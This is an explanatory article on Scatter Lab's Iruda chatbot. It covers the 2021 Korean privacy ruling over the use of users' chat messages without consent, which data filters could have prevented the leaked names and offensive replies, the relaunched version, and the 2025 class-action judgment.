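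The sample was riskier than the database in one respect, because it kept whole conversations together. A mutual friend could recognize a couple from a first name, a neighbourhood and a relationship, even if a stranger might not.

### The decision of April 2021

On 28 April 2021 the commission ruled that Scatter Lab had broken Korea's Personal Information Protection Act in eight ways. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, splits the penalty into 55.5 million and 47.8 million won. The total of 103.3 million won was worth about $92,900, or 15 cents for each user whose messages were used in training. It was about 1% of the 9.1 billion won in penalties that Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) says the commission imposed in 2021.

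The main legal ground was consent. The two apps' privacy policies mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The commission rejected this because users seeking dating advice could not have guessed from those words that a chatbot would send their messages to strangers. Scatter Lab had therefore used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

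The GitHub sample broke a separate rule. Korean law treats data as pseudonymized when a company has replaced or removed the details that point to a person. Article 28-2(2) of the act forbids anyone who shares such data from including information that could be used to identify someone. The sample contained first names and neighbourhoods, which could be used that way even without surnames.

Other violations concerned how the company ran its apps. It had processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, kept the data of members who had left, and failed to delete the data of people inactive for over a year or store it separately. It had also collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports 48,000 such children for Text At, 120,000 for Science of Love and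 39,000 for Iruda.

The commission's chairperson, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed about the decision. Park (2021), in *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석*, a lawyer's commentary on the case, points out that Korea had recently amended the act to allow pseudonymization for developing new services, so a company that lacks usable consent may try to scrub its text instead. But it is nearly impossible to find every piece of personal information in free text, and a company can hardly judge how much scrubbing is enough. Park thinks the law should not punish a company that misses something without intent or gross negligence.

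The commission found no attempt by Scatter Lab to remove personal information from the training text, so the fact that filters can miss names would not have helped the company there.

### What each step would have caught

The table matches the reported failures to the filtering step most likely to have stopped them.

| Reported failure | Step most likely to catch it | What could still get through |
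|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses in replies | A minimum number of different writers per sentence | Names that many users wrote about |
| Bank account numbers in replies | Deleting digits | Numbers written out as words |
| "Disgusting" in answer to a question about lesbians | A check on the message and reply together | Questions that use a code word for the group |
| "They inevitably have to die" in answer to a question about disabled people | The same check, or a human reader | Milder replies with the same meaning |
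| Names in the GitHub sample | A human reader before publication | Details that only friends would recognize |
| Children's data | None; the apps needed an age check | |
| Messages used without valid consent | None | |

A frequency threshold that counts distinct users would have prevented most of the privacy damage without recognizing names, because few sentences about Jihoon's new flat would come from five different users. It would also have removed much of Iruda's charm, since common phrases sound less like a particular friend. Many short email replies occur only once in a corpus, and intimate chat is probably no more repetitive, so the list of replies would have been shorter. People might then have been able to read it.

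One person could have checked all 1,431 sentences in the GitHub sample by hand in about four hours, at ten seconds each.

A frequency threshold would not have stopped the insults, because thousands of women must have written "disgusting" to someone, usually about food or the weather. The word became hateful when Iruda sent it in answer to a question about lesbians, as did "They look creepy" in answer to one about Black people. No sensible blocklist would contain either reply, and only a check of the question and reply together could have stopped them reliably.

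Scatter Lab relied on keywords instead. The chief executive told 채 that about 2,000 people had tried Iruda for some six months before the launch, and that the company had banned biased and violent words from those conversations. It was not enough, because 820,000 people eventually talked to the chatbot. Say that one user in 10,000 would ask a question that brings out a certain slur. The chance that none of the 2,000 testers asks it is

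(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82 percent

while about 82 of the 820,000 users will. A longer pilot with the same people would have helped only a little. Testers who deliberately asked about minorities would probably have found the worst replies in an afternoon, since the questions that users published were not subtle.

None of these filters could fix the lack of consent. A filter checks what a sentence contains, but a harmless sentence like "Did you eat yet?" came from the same chats, under the same privacy policy, as a sentence with a name in it. Before any filtering began, someone needed to check whether the people who wrote the messages had agreed to this use.

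### The second Iruda

Scatter Lab said in January 2021 that it would destroy the database and the model once the investigators had finished. In August it told 채 that it had erased the databases and conversations collected for the chatbot. In the same interview, the chief executive described the safeguards planned for a new version. The company had rewritten the terms of Science of Love and was asking users for consent again. It was removing identifying details more strictly than the government suggested, with regular evaluations by outside experts. Three people would check whether each piece of data was discriminatory, and members of the public would test the chatbot before release. Scatter Lab relaunched Iruda in 2022.

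The largest change was that the new Iruda would reply only with sentences that were not in the database. For example, if it had learned "I'm still doing this", it might reply "I'm working hard".

This means giving up the fixed list of replies. For most systems that is a real loss, but Scatter Lab lost little, since nobody could have read 100 million sentences anyway. Generating new wording also prevents the chatbot from repeating a woman's message exactly. But a model can still reword a private fact, so the protection depends on what the company removes before training.

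The three checkers address the offensive replies only if they see the conversation around them. The chief executive recognized this problem and gave the example "I don't like that person", which is discriminatory in some conversations and not in others. Three people who read that sentence alone will agree that it is harmless, so using three checkers instead of one will not help.

### The users' lawsuit

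About 300 users joined the first round of a collective lawsuit in January 2021, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court found the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had pseudonymized the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was "scientific research", which needs no consent.

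Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reports damages of 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, or about $73 to $290. Scatter Lab appealed, so the judgment may change. Each award is small, but if all 600,000 users had sued and received the lowest amount, the company would have owed 60 billion won, about 580 times the commission's penalty.

### Korean guidance since then

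With its 2021 decision, the commission announced on-site advice for AI developers and a checklist for reviewing their own handling of personal information. According to Chambers, a company planning an AI service can now also work out a plan with the commission beforehand if it is unsure how the privacy act applies. Scatter Lab could have used such a procedure to ask whether "new service development" covered a chatbot.

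A Korean guideline on protecting users of generative AI, *생성형 인공지능 서비스 이용자 보호 가이드라인* (2025), also covers how services manage the collection and use of what people type into them, and includes examples of practice.

Scatter Lab now runs zeta, an entertainment service in which people interact with AI. According to 이데일리's *스캐터랩, 대표 직속 안전 전담팀 신설…제타 이용자 보호 체계 강화* (2026), the company announced on 17 November that it had set up a zeta safety team that the chief executive leads directly.
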